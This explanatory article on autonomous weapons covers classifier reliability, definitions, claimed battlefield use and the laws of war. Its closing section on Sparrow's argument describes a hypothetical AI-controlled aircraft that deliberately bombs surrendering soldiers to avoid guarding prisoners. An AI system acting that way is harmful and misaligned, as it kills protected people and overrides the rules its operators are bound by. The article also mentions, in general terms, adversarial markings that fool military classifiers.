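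A farmer driving a tractor in the emptied area still has a 5% chance of being flagged, the same as each bystander in the inhabited area. The calculation assumes that the 95% figure will hold in use, but real classifiers often do worse in conditions they were not trained for.

### When the scene changes

Engineers call it distribution shift when the images a system receives in use differ systematically from those it was trained on, for example because of a new season, landscape or camera angle.

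Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much vehicle recognition in radar images depends on the ground around the vehicle. On the field's standard collection of ten types of military vehicle, his classifier was right 99.1% of the time. He then trained and tested it with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each picture. It still scored 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. The standard score therefore can't show whether a classifier has learned to recognise the vehicles or the ground around them.

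Shaya used a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models to test the effect of changing the surroundings. After training on pictures from sandstone and bare soil, the classifier scored 96.8% on further pictures from the same places but only 22.8% in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Removing the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background caused some of the errors. A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. Accuracy also fell when the radar's viewing angle changed, averaging 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees.

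In another of his experiments, perhaps more worrying for a weapon, most vehicle models had training pictures from the test angle and a few did not. The classifier mostly mistook those few for models it had been trained on from that angle. A military classifier with gaps in its training pictures might similarly label an unfamiliar civilian vehicle as military. These tests required the classifier to identify the exact vehicle model, which is much harder than telling a bus from a tank, and Shaya's paper is a preprint, so the percentages don't carry over directly to weapons.

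The problem is also difficult to notice during a war, because nobody supplies the correct answers to check the detector's outputs against. Engineers can estimate accuracy from the outputs alone, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that common methods of doing this tend to overestimate it when conditions shift.

### What the public tests measure

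Researchers from European research institutes and arms companies tested freely available detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway, some of them in snow or rain (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*). The frames showed people, civilian vehicles and military vehicles such as T-72 tanks. The detectors were trained on civilian pictures and had to find only two classes, "person" and "vehicle".

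The best detector scored 29.3% in average precision. This measure combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right, so it is not the percentage of correct answers. A box counts as right only if it overlaps the object closely enough. On a stricter version of the measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects (less than about 32 by 32 pixels) seen from the air. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best score for all aerial images from 18.7% to 27.1%, but made the detectors worse at ground level.

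The scores are low partly because of how they were measured, since a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could count as a miss. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train on military images. Ukrainian companies do this, often starting from the same family of free software, so their systems may do considerably better. Outsiders can't check, because armies and companies keep most of their data to themselves. Liezenga and colleagues' own collection is closed to people outside their project.

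Bloomberg reported in 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent, that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Project Maven system. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%. Maven has changed a lot since then, so these figures are weak evidence of how it performs now.

More recent public figures mostly measure how often a whole weapon hits its target. Helsing says its HX-2 drone achieved hit rates at or near 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights, with the drone tracking targets despite electronic interference. But in Ukraine's Donbas region, the HX-2 hit its target in only 5 of 14 deployments, according to Politico figures cited by The Jerusalem Post. Europarabct reports that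 most of the losses came from problems with the system itself.

Helsing told DW that the drone had not flown enough at the front for a fundamental assessment. That is fair for a sample of 14, but the sample in the successful exercise was hardly larger. Results can also change quickly as companies fix faults. Virtus, an attack drone from the German company Stark, missed in all four attempts in trials reported in October 2025, but by December Germany's top general was citing a hit probability above 90%, according to DroneXL (2026).

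None of these numbers measures how well a weapon selects targets. A drone can select the right truck and miss it because its motor fails, or select the wrong truck and hit it. To judge a weapon that searches for targets, people would need to know how often it attacks things it shouldn't, in the terrain and weather where its users intend to send it. No army or manufacturer appears to have published such a figure for a weapon in service.

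### Decoys, surrender and injury

Enemies also cause errors on purpose. Russia and Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and CSIS reports that these confuse both recognition software and human operators. It also says AI can spot decoys that people miss. Both can be true at different times, because developers retrain their software on new decoys and the other side then changes the decoys. Someone with several kinds of sensor may recognize a decoy because it gives off no heat or leaves no tracks, but a cheap drone has only a camera.

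Adversarial patterns are more specific to learned classifiers. Someone with access to a similar classifier can calculate markings that make it more likely to mislabel a truck, even though a person would just see a truck with odd paint. Researchers have shown this repeatedly in laboratories. It is harder outdoors, where distance, angle and light keep changing, and there is little public evidence of how well it works against weapons in use.

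A weapon may correctly identify a soldier and still be wrong to attack, because the laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that current technology does not understand "contextual signals" in the way a human does.

A developer could train the drone's software to recognise raised hands or a white flag. But a soldier may surrender by dropping a rifle or walking slowly towards the drone, and someone who lies still may be wounded or taking aim. From a distance, any of these cues may fill only a few pixels. A pilot watching the video might recognise one of them and call off the attack, unless jamming has already cut the link to the drone.

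## Which weapons count as autonomous, and have any been used in war?

A drone that flies to a truck someone has marked and a drone that looks for trucks by itself can be the same machine with different settings. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon draw the line between the two. Governments disagree about exactly where to draw it and whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by how an army uses it. Depending on the definition, armies have used autonomous weapons for more than a century or have never used one.

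### Four definitions

The United States has had an official definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012. The Department of Defense's current directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". (To engage a target means to attack it.) The 2012 text had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, but it makes little difference because the new text defines an operator as a person. The wording will probably change again, since a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

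The Red Cross uses almost the same test. Since 2021 it has called a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, once its sensors find a match with a target profile.

In Geneva, the expert group that drafts text for the CCW, the GGE on LAWS, worked on its own definition for years. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, covered a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group agreed on a slightly different version in September 2026. According to Lundgren and Wood, it requires that the system be able to attack in a way that kills, and that nobody "operating the system" intervenes.

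China's definition is much narrower. In a working paper of 2018 it listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- No human intervenes in it or controls it at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

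In 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and put weapons that stay under human control in a separate "acceptable" category. So the list covers the weapons China would be willing to see banned, and China doesn't deny that others have autonomy.

### "Identify"

The Geneva group dropped "identify" from its text in May 2025 and restored it in December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the law professor Aurel Sari argues that the group should have left it out. The restored text joins three verbs with "and", so a weapon has to do all three things by itself to count as autonomous. A government could then argue that its weapon was not autonomous because its operators had done some of the identifying.

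Sari objects that people always do some of the identifying. The designers and operators of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars, decide in advance that hostile radars are military objectives. They assemble a library of radar signals and set how close a match has to be. After launch, the weapon detects a signal, checks it against the library and picks one particular radar. People and the machine therefore share both identification and selection, so Sari would ask which tasks the machine performs after launch instead of debating the words "identify" and "select".

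The US directive avoids the problem almost by accident. Its glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets", so "select" also covers identifying. The Geneva group kept all three verbs, "identify", "select" and "engage". The difference probably won't matter for a drone that searches for tanks, which does all three on any reading, but it leaves room for argument about simpler weapons.

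### "Without intervention"

Somebody always intervenes at some point, if only to build and launch the weapon. The word "further" in the US definition makes clear that activating a weapon doesn't count as intervening. The final Geneva text refers to a human "operating the system", which seems to exclude earlier involvement in a similar way, since a programmer who wrote the target profile a year earlier is not operating the weapon.

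A definition must also specify how precisely a person has to choose the target for a weapon not to count as autonomous. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected either the individual target or a "specific target group". Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

The Geneva text draws nearly the same line. The December draft stated only in general terms that a weapon still counted as autonomous if an operator had set the "parameters" of the target. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the newer wording in the final session, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. He said a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have spotted.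 If they name only a class of target and the weapon selects targets within it, the weapon is still autonomous.

This distinction can be hard to apply during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that people chose. The directive doesn't specify how tightly bound a group has to be.

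Under the US directive, a weapon can count as autonomous whether or not a person can stop it. The directive includes a subcategory of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which attack without waiting for approval but which an operator can override. China's list, by contrast, excludes any weapon with a working stop button.

### "Can" and "is capable of"

The definitions also differ over weapons that could choose targets if the army using them allowed it. The Geneva paragraph on this was still open in the final session. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists suggestions from the chair on that paragraph alone, dated 31 August 2026, the session's first day. Four days later, the chair put on record that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole paragraph. He said the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function.

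On that reading, a drone that can find and attack targets by itself is a lethal autonomous weapon even if a pilot approves every strike. American policy gives more weight to intended use. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. Its flow chart exempts a weapon from review by senior officials if the military intends to use it only against such targets.

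Anduril, an American arms company, makes a family of drones called Altius that may count as autonomous under one definition but not the other. According to Just Security, these drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves, and could plausibly count as autonomous. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The Pentagon could therefore treat the drones as semi-autonomous, while the Geneva text would cover them if they can in fact attack without the operator.

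The chair's explanation is not binding. Turkey said in the same meeting that it regards the characterisation as descriptive and that it does not limit later understandings. The December draft had already left the group free to exclude certain types of system in future.

### "Lethal"

The word "lethal" excludes very little from the Geneva talks, which also cover weapons not meant to kill people. The December draft did not exclude a weapon even if its users could employ it only to wound people or destroy objects. Under the final text, a weapon counts as lethal if it can attack in a way that kills. A drone built to attack tanks qualifies because tanks have crews.

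Lundgren and Wood think that lethality mostly describes how people use a weapon. A household hammer can kill, and a bomb dropped on an empty vehicle may kill no one. They call the Geneva wording far too broad, since a system that shoots only at objects can still cause deaths when the debris falls on an inhabited area. The word "lethal" would presumably still exclude a system that can only jam radio signals.

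Neither the US definition nor that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes the word "lethal". The ICRC is more concerned with what a weapon targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the characterisation in the July draft, calling it "workable and principled", and asks for a separate ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents people. The ban would cover a drone that looks for soldiers on foot but not one that looks for tanks, although both are lethal.

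### Five weapons under four definitions

The table applies each definition to the same five weapons. Some entries are judgements, because the texts don't mention most of these weapons by name.

| Weapon | US directive (2023) | Red Cross | Geneva text (2026) | China's list (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Out: it fits the wording, but the directive exempts mines | In | Unclear: a pressure plate hardly "identifies" anything | Out: it can't learn |
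| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | In, as operator-supervised | In | In | Out: the crew can stop it |
| Harpy | In | In | In | Out: it attacks only radars and can't learn |
| Drone with terminal guidance only | Out: semi-autonomous | Out | Out | Out |
| Drone that searches an area for a class of target | In | In | In | Out, unless it also has the other four features |

Being "in" has different consequences in different columns. Under the US directive, senior officials usually review a weapon that is "in" before formal development and again before it enters service. The ship's gun needs no such review, because the directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects rather than people.

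The classification of the drone with terminal guidance is the least certain. It doesn't count as autonomous because a pilot has marked a particular target. But if its software can also search for targets, the Geneva text covers it, even if nobody uses that function. The US directive counts some "fire and forget" weapons, which find their target after launch, as semi-autonomous if the operator's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the sensor switches on. A drone sent at a lone truck in a field could meet this condition, but the same drone sent down a busy road probably wouldn't.

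None of the five weapons has every feature on China's list. The mine comes closest, since it can kill, needs no human operator, is hard to stop once armed and goes off no matter who steps on it. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that strike indiscriminately, so a ban limited to weapons that fit China's list would change very little.

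### Should there be a single definition?

Lundgren and Wood argue that people should choose a definition to suit its purpose, much as an engineer accepts an approximation that works. They want a basic definition to be neutral. For example, it shouldn't settle the moral or legal argument in advance, or be worded to guarantee that the thing it describes does or doesn't exist.

Their example of the second fault comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence. In 2017 the ministry required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that no machine then in service could have met. In the same document, it declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. The ministry has since softened the wording.

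Lundgren and Wood find the first fault in a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also change the rules it follows. They argue that an army couldn't properly test a weapon that rewrites its rules in the field, so using one would be illegal, and anyone who starts from this definition has to end up with a ban. This criticism seems a little unfair, because Taddeo and Blanchard wrote only that such a weapon "may" have this ability. It applies more strongly to China's list, under which a weapon must both learn and kill indiscriminately to count as autonomous.

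They also criticise the broad definition that the United States and the Red Cross share. Read literally, it covers military dogs and human soldiers, who also select and engage targets. It might also cover a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda, yet it excludes an autonomous weapon that is broken. Lundgren and Wood therefore limit their basic definition to machines and what they do when working properly. People can add details such as which steps of an attack the weapon performs alone, how much autonomy it has in each, and whether it targets people or objects.

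This approach won't end the argument in Geneva, because a treaty has to say which weapons it covers, and governments would fight over the added details as they have over the verbs. But it is very useful for reading reports from wars, where "autonomous" may mean that a drone navigates by itself, steers itself in the last seconds of a dive or chooses its own target. Only choosing its own target makes a drone an autonomous weapon in the US, Red Cross or Geneva sense.

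### Weapons that already select their own targets

Under the broad definitions, autonomous weapons have clearly been used in war. Mines were killing people without anyone choosing the particular victim long before computers existed. Navies have had automatic close-in guns for decades. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx gun on the frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when the battleship USS *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The gun selected the strips as its target and fired, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

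The Harpy has been able to detect and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. Sari gives the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, as a more advanced example already in service. In one of its modes, the bomb learns before the strike what certain types of target look like, then compares its camera images with what it has learned. Its users decide whether it may attack a secondary target, so the bomb's existence doesn't show what any air force has allowed it to do.

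Most people who ask whether armies have used "killer robots" mean a mobile weapon that searches an area for people or vehicles and attacks a target that no person chose. The evidence that armies have used such weapons is much weaker.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim concerns the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives into its target and explodes. In March 2021 the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted down convoys and retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, using combat drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2. The panel added that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Many news outlets reported that a robot might have hunted people by itself for the first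 time.

The panel claimed less than that. Because its text uses the word "or", it doesn't tie any particular attack to a drone that chose its own target, and the panel named no one killed by such a drone. Attacking without a data connection is also weak evidence that a drone chose its own target, since a drone with terminal guidance can do the same after its pilot has marked one. The word "find" does suggest a search, but the panel published no flight log or mission settings to show that one took place.

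STM, which makes the Kargu-2, disputes the story. According to Just Security, the company says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes entirely. STM obviously doesn't want a reputation for selling robots that kill on their own, and its intentions for the drone don't show how a militia in Libya used it. The Kargu-2 almost certainly reached Libya, but nobody has proved that one selected its own target there, and six years later it seems unlikely that anyone will.

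### Drones in Russia's war against Ukraine

Most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine have only terminal guidance, which steers the drone to a target its pilot has already picked. These drones are not autonomous weapons under any of the four definitions, unless their software can do more than their pilots use it for.

One of the first claims that drones had attacked without human oversight came from a manufacturer. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had done so on a small scale. Saker was well placed to know, but it was also selling the drone, and it provided no record of a particular strike that outsiders could check.

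The main Russian case is the V2U, an attack drone that Russia began using in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without any contact with an operator. The Ukrainians have examined captured drones, so their account is better evidence than a manufacturer's marketing. But they also have reasons to stress the danger of Russian weapons, and examiners can more easily learn from a captured computer what a drone could do than what it did on its last flight. The Institute for the Study of War assessed in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still depended on operators to identify targets, which also suggests caution about the V2U.

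Just Security's account does not show that Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, used autonomous weapons, though the attack is sometimes cited as another example. The drones could keep flying after losing their radio signal, and they used image recognition to identify and prioritise targets, but operators still selected the final groups of targets on their screens. A row of parked bombers chosen by an operator would count as a specific target group under the US directive and probably under the Geneva text. The software may have determined which aircraft to hit first, but that isn't enough to make a weapon autonomous under either document.

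In November 2025, a pilot told Reuters that when he sets a point 2–3 km away from a car, his system adjusts to the car. This case is harder to classify because a recording of the flight would not show whether the pilot or the software chose the target. The pilot chose it if he already had that car in mind, but the software chose it if he knew only that there would be vehicles in the area.

The Hornet and the ZIR kit can do more than this. Ukraine has used more than 10,000 Hornets, according to Rozouvan's article, but nobody has published how many Hornets, or how many drones with the ZIR kit, attacked without a pilot choosing the target.

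At least one Russian or Ukrainian unit had probably let a drone choose its own target by late 2026, since software like this is available and jamming is a strong reason to use it. Claims from several independent sources support this, but it is still an inference. No public case in Ukraine combines an identified strike with data showing that the drone, rather than a person, selected the target.

### Why the answers differ

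Whether autonomous weapons are already in use as of November 2026 depends on the definition. Lundgren and Wood say that radar-hunting missiles, missile interceptors and landmines already qualify under the definition they consider standard. It can also be correct to say there is no evidence of fully autonomous lethal attacks, if "fully autonomous" means that a drone searched for people or vehicles and verifiably killed someone without a human choosing the target. Nobody has come close to using a weapon that meets China's list.

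In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. But the US Navy has guns that select and attack incoming missiles in automatic mode, and the Pentagon's directive classes such guns as autonomous weapons. The denial therefore holds only if it excludes older automatic systems, as the official presumably intended. Just Security finds no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may change. The Bloomberg story also describes revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, according to which the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

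Even with an agreed definition, someone who sees a newer drone dive at a truck usually can't tell whether a pilot marked the truck a few seconds earlier or the software found it. Monitoring the radio could show that the drone had lost its link, but not whether the pilot had already chosen the target. Wreckage may still hold the processor and software, which show what the drone was able to do. That could be enough to classify it under the Geneva text, which is about capability, but it wouldn't show that the drone used that capability.

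To prove that a weapon chose its own target on a particular flight, investigators would need its mission settings and onboard log, ideally with the video and an account from the crew. The army that launched the weapon and the company that built it hold nearly all of this evidence, if it survived the explosion. Both may prefer to keep it secret to hide how the weapon works or to avoid blame for what it hit. But a company looking for buyers may claim more autonomy than its drone has ever used in combat.

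## Can autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war, and who answers for their errors?

International humanitarian law binds people and the states and armed groups they fight for, not weapons, so an autonomous weapon complies with it only in the sense that people can use it lawfully. This is difficult mostly because attackers are supposed to judge a target in its circumstances, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to do this before anyone knows exactly what it will hit.

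Suppose an enemy air-defence unit, with two missile launchers and a radar vehicle, is hiding among trees near a main road. The vehicles move every few hours. A commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It will search a strip five kilometres long for up to an hour and attack the first vehicle that matches its target profile. Jamming will probably cut its radio link, so nobody will be able to call it back.

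*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a similar strike in a crowded city. It lists facts that could change the legal answer, such as decoy transmitters, rooftop antennas on overlapping frequencies and civilian traffic around the moving vehicles. It deliberately leaves the answer to readers.

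### Distinction: what will the weapon hit?

Most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature, which won't change within an hour, but a bakery van meets it only while soldiers are using it. If they return the van to the baker ten minutes after a munition is launched at it, the van is a civilian object again, and the munition has no way of detecting the change.

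Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. It could begin when the munition dives, or the whole hour could count as a single attack. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that each strike is an attack that begins on activation, since that is the last moment when a person can judge it. The CCW's protocol on mines supports this reading because it applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. The commander must therefore satisfy herself before launch that every strike the munition might make, anywhere in the strip and at any time in the hour, would be lawful.

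The ICRC limits that standard to reasonably foreseeable changes, and elsewhere in the same paper it asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. No weapon could meet the standard if it were taken literally, since any bomb can go astray.

The commander needs to know what else on that road could match the target profile. Perhaps nothing will if the profile combines a radar signal with the outline of a launcher, but a timber lorry might if the profile is only the outline of a large vehicle with a long load. The ICRC says it would be an indiscriminate attack to send such a weapon after troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or to launch it without knowing what else could trigger it. A low error rate on a test range therefore isn't enough if nobody has tested the munition on timber lorries.

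Judging people in advance is much harder. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base loses protection during the theft if he means to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for personal gain. States even disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC lists France and Belgium among those that read it as surrender, and Canada and the United States among those that read it as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of violations.

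Comparison with artillery gives the commander only a limited defence. An artillery officer can lawfully shell a trench without seeing whether a soldier in it has just been wounded. Protocol I protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. But artillery crews fire at a position, while a munition that hunts soldiers picks out individuals with a camera that may well show raised hands. A court could ask why nobody had equipped the munition to recognise them. The ICRC adds that using many such weapons at once could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

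### Proportionality: how much harm, and for what?

A commander weighs civilian harm against military advantage based on what she could reasonably foresee before the attack, not on how it turned out. Crews firing long-range missiles also rely on a judgement made in advance, but they know where the missile is supposed to land. A commander using an autonomous weapon may not know where it will strike, and the location can affect whether the attack is lawful. A missile launcher is a military objective both in an empty field and in traffic beside a bus, but attacking it beside the bus could be disproportionate.

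Foreseeable indirect harm counts too, such as a burning launcher blocking the only road to a hospital. The military advantage can also change during the flight. If the air force plans a raid for six o'clock, destroying the launchers at half past five may save several aircraft, but destroying them at seven may achieve much less.

States have long disagreed about how to measure this advantage. The United States and ten other Western countries assess it for an attack as a whole instead of strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this approach for loitering weapons that hunt radars as part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system, which is close to the mission here. It does not accept the approach for unrelated strikes that happen during the same flight.

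The commander can deal with much of the uncertainty by assuming the worst. If a strike beside the heaviest traffic she can foresee would be proportionate, so would a strike in an empty field, provided the advantage is the same. If the strike beside traffic would be disproportionate, she can shorten the flight, launch at night or program the munition to stay away from the road.

It is less clear whether she may average the harm over the possible outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the munition has a 2% chance of striking beside a bus and killing 30 civilians, and a 98% chance of harming none. The average is 0.6 deaths, which many commanders would accept to destroy a missile launcher. Few would go ahead if they knew the strike would kill 30. The ICRC wants every possible strike to comply, which seems to rule out averaging if someone can foresee the bus. The protocol refers only to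 harm that "may be expected", and lawyers could argue that this either permits averaging or forbids it.

### Precautions: what else could the commander do?

The commander must check the target, choose her means with care, and do everything feasible to cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking into account both military and humanitarian considerations.

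The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch, which makes it hard to apply to this munition. The ICRC says that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. It also argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse an attacker from a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. So although the commander can't feasibly cancel once the radio link is jammed, that may not excuse her choice of a weapon she couldn't call back.

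The better weapon depends on what she has. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, so a pilot could watch the road and break off the dive. If she has one within range, the law may require her to use it. Without one, the autonomous munition could be the most careful option available. Unguided artillery would leave the choice of target to people but scatter shells across the road, and a crewed aircraft would have to fly within reach of the missiles. A rule that always favoured human control would sometimes increase the harm to civilians.

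She can also take precautions before launch, such as sending a reconnaissance drone to look at the traffic or setting the munition to destroy itself after 20 minutes. The ICRC considers self-deactivation useful but not enough by itself to satisfy the duty. Warning drivers would probably make the launchers leave, and the law doesn't require a warning when circumstances don't permit one. Persi Paoli and colleagues also ask whether anyone trained and tested the weapon for cluttered surroundings, and how much knowing this would affect the commander's decision. She can know it only if the army or manufacturer has told her.

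### Does the law need new rules?

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing arguments for further restrictions, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It added that states should choose their own forms of human control. Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement in the Geneva group's final report create no legal standards beyond existing IHL, another United Nations transcript shows. Among scholars, the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt has argued since 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that existing rules can govern their use.

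The ICRC agrees that existing law forbids a great deal, including any weapon whose users can't direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. It still wants new rules because states disagree about what limits the existing ones impose. It also cites landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and again in 1996. Most states decided that these restrictions had failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 they adopted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

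The two positions lead to the same answer for only some versions of the mission. Several entries in the table are judgements.

| Version of the mission | Existing law alone | With the ICRC's proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence vehicles, road closed to civilians | Lawful if the target profile is reliable | Lawful, with limits on time and area, and supervision or self-destruction |
| Same vehicles, traffic on the road | Depends on the expected harm and the alternatives | Unlawful, because civilians are present |
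| Ordinary lorries that the enemy uses to carry missiles | Very likely unlawful if civilians drive similar lorries there | Unlawful, because the lorries are not military by nature |
| Crew members on foot | Disputed | Unlawful, because the targets are people |
| Software that changes what it attacks during the flight | Probably unlawful | Unlawful |

The dispute is mainly about traffic on the road and crew members on foot. If traffic is light and no better weapon is available, a careful commander might lawfully attack the launchers today, but the ICRC's rule would forbid it. That is a real drawback, particularly if the launchers then shoot down an aircraft. But existing law relies on the commander's own judgement, made in advance and under pressure, and outsiders may never learn how she reached it. The ICRC's limits would forbid some lawful attacks to prevent a larger number of unlawful ones.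 Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well armies would apply the existing rules without those limits.

An earlier UN study, summarised by Persi Paoli and colleagues, found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons are old disagreements about international humanitarian law that autonomy makes worse. That counts against a treaty that only restates general principles, since governments would keep arguing over matters such as the "attack as a whole". A rule that allows autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians would largely avoid these arguments.

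The ICRC's case against unpredictable weapons is weaker for machine learning. The ICRC says that weapons incorporating machine learning are likely to have unpredictable effects, which is fair for software that continues to learn after launch. But developers can freeze a classifier before use, and then the same picture will normally get the same answer. It may be impossible to explain why the classifier flagged a particular lorry, but testers can estimate how often it flags lorries in conditions like those of the test.

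The ICRC wants users to be able to "understand, predict and explain" a weapon's functioning and effects. This standard would exclude most modern image recognition if users must be able to explain each individual choice, but a well-tested munition could meet it if they only need to know when and how often the weapon goes wrong. According to the ICRC's August working paper, the Geneva group also asked for explainability in its July 2026 draft, along with predictability, reliability and traceability, which raises the same question.

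### Legal review before a weapon enters service

Lawyers should examine a weapon long before any commander receives it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each government reviews its own weapons, usually through military lawyers who consult engineers and testers. In an event notice on UNODA's page for the 2026 talks, SIPRI places these reviews in the procurement phase, when officials also specify how people will interact with the weapon.

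The protocol has more than 170 parties, but researchers have identified regular review procedures in only about 20 states. Other states may keep their procedures secret. The United States is not a party but requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. No international body checks the results of reviews, and governments rarely publish them. A state that imports the munition also has to review it, but may have little evidence besides the seller's test data.

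A reviewer considers a weapon's normal or expected use, not each attack. He might approve the munition for open country and forbid its use near roads with civilian traffic. This helps the commander only if she receives that restriction with the weapon.

Frequent software updates make weapon reviews much harder to apply. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including how it selects targets. An artillery shell seldom changes after its review, but developers may retrain the munition's classifier every few weeks to deal with new decoys, and each retraining can change which vehicles it attacks. If a review takes six months, the army must use either old software or software that nobody has reviewed.

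Lawyers and engineers could agree on a set of tests in advance and run every new version through them. This seems the only practical way to review frequent updates, but the tests would have to keep up with changes in season, terrain and enemy equipment, or a version could pass and still fail at the front. Even this doesn't work for software that continues to learn in flight, because no reviewer sees the version that makes the attack.

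### Sparrow's argument that nobody is responsible

Even a reviewed weapon in careful hands will sometimes hit the wrong vehicle. Suppose that the munition dives at a minibus and kills nine people. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that once weapons become autonomous enough, there may be nobody whom anyone can fairly blame for such deaths. Others call this a responsibility gap. His own example is an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for doing so, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. His argument goes as follows:

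1. People can fight a war justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow thinks that we owe this to our enemies as a minimum of respect, and that without it nobody could prosecute war crimes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
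3. The commander is responsible when a shell lands off target, because she accepted that risk. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, her orders no longer determine what it does, and it would be unfair to punish her for it.
4. The machine can't be responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer in the way that punishment requires.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is unethical.

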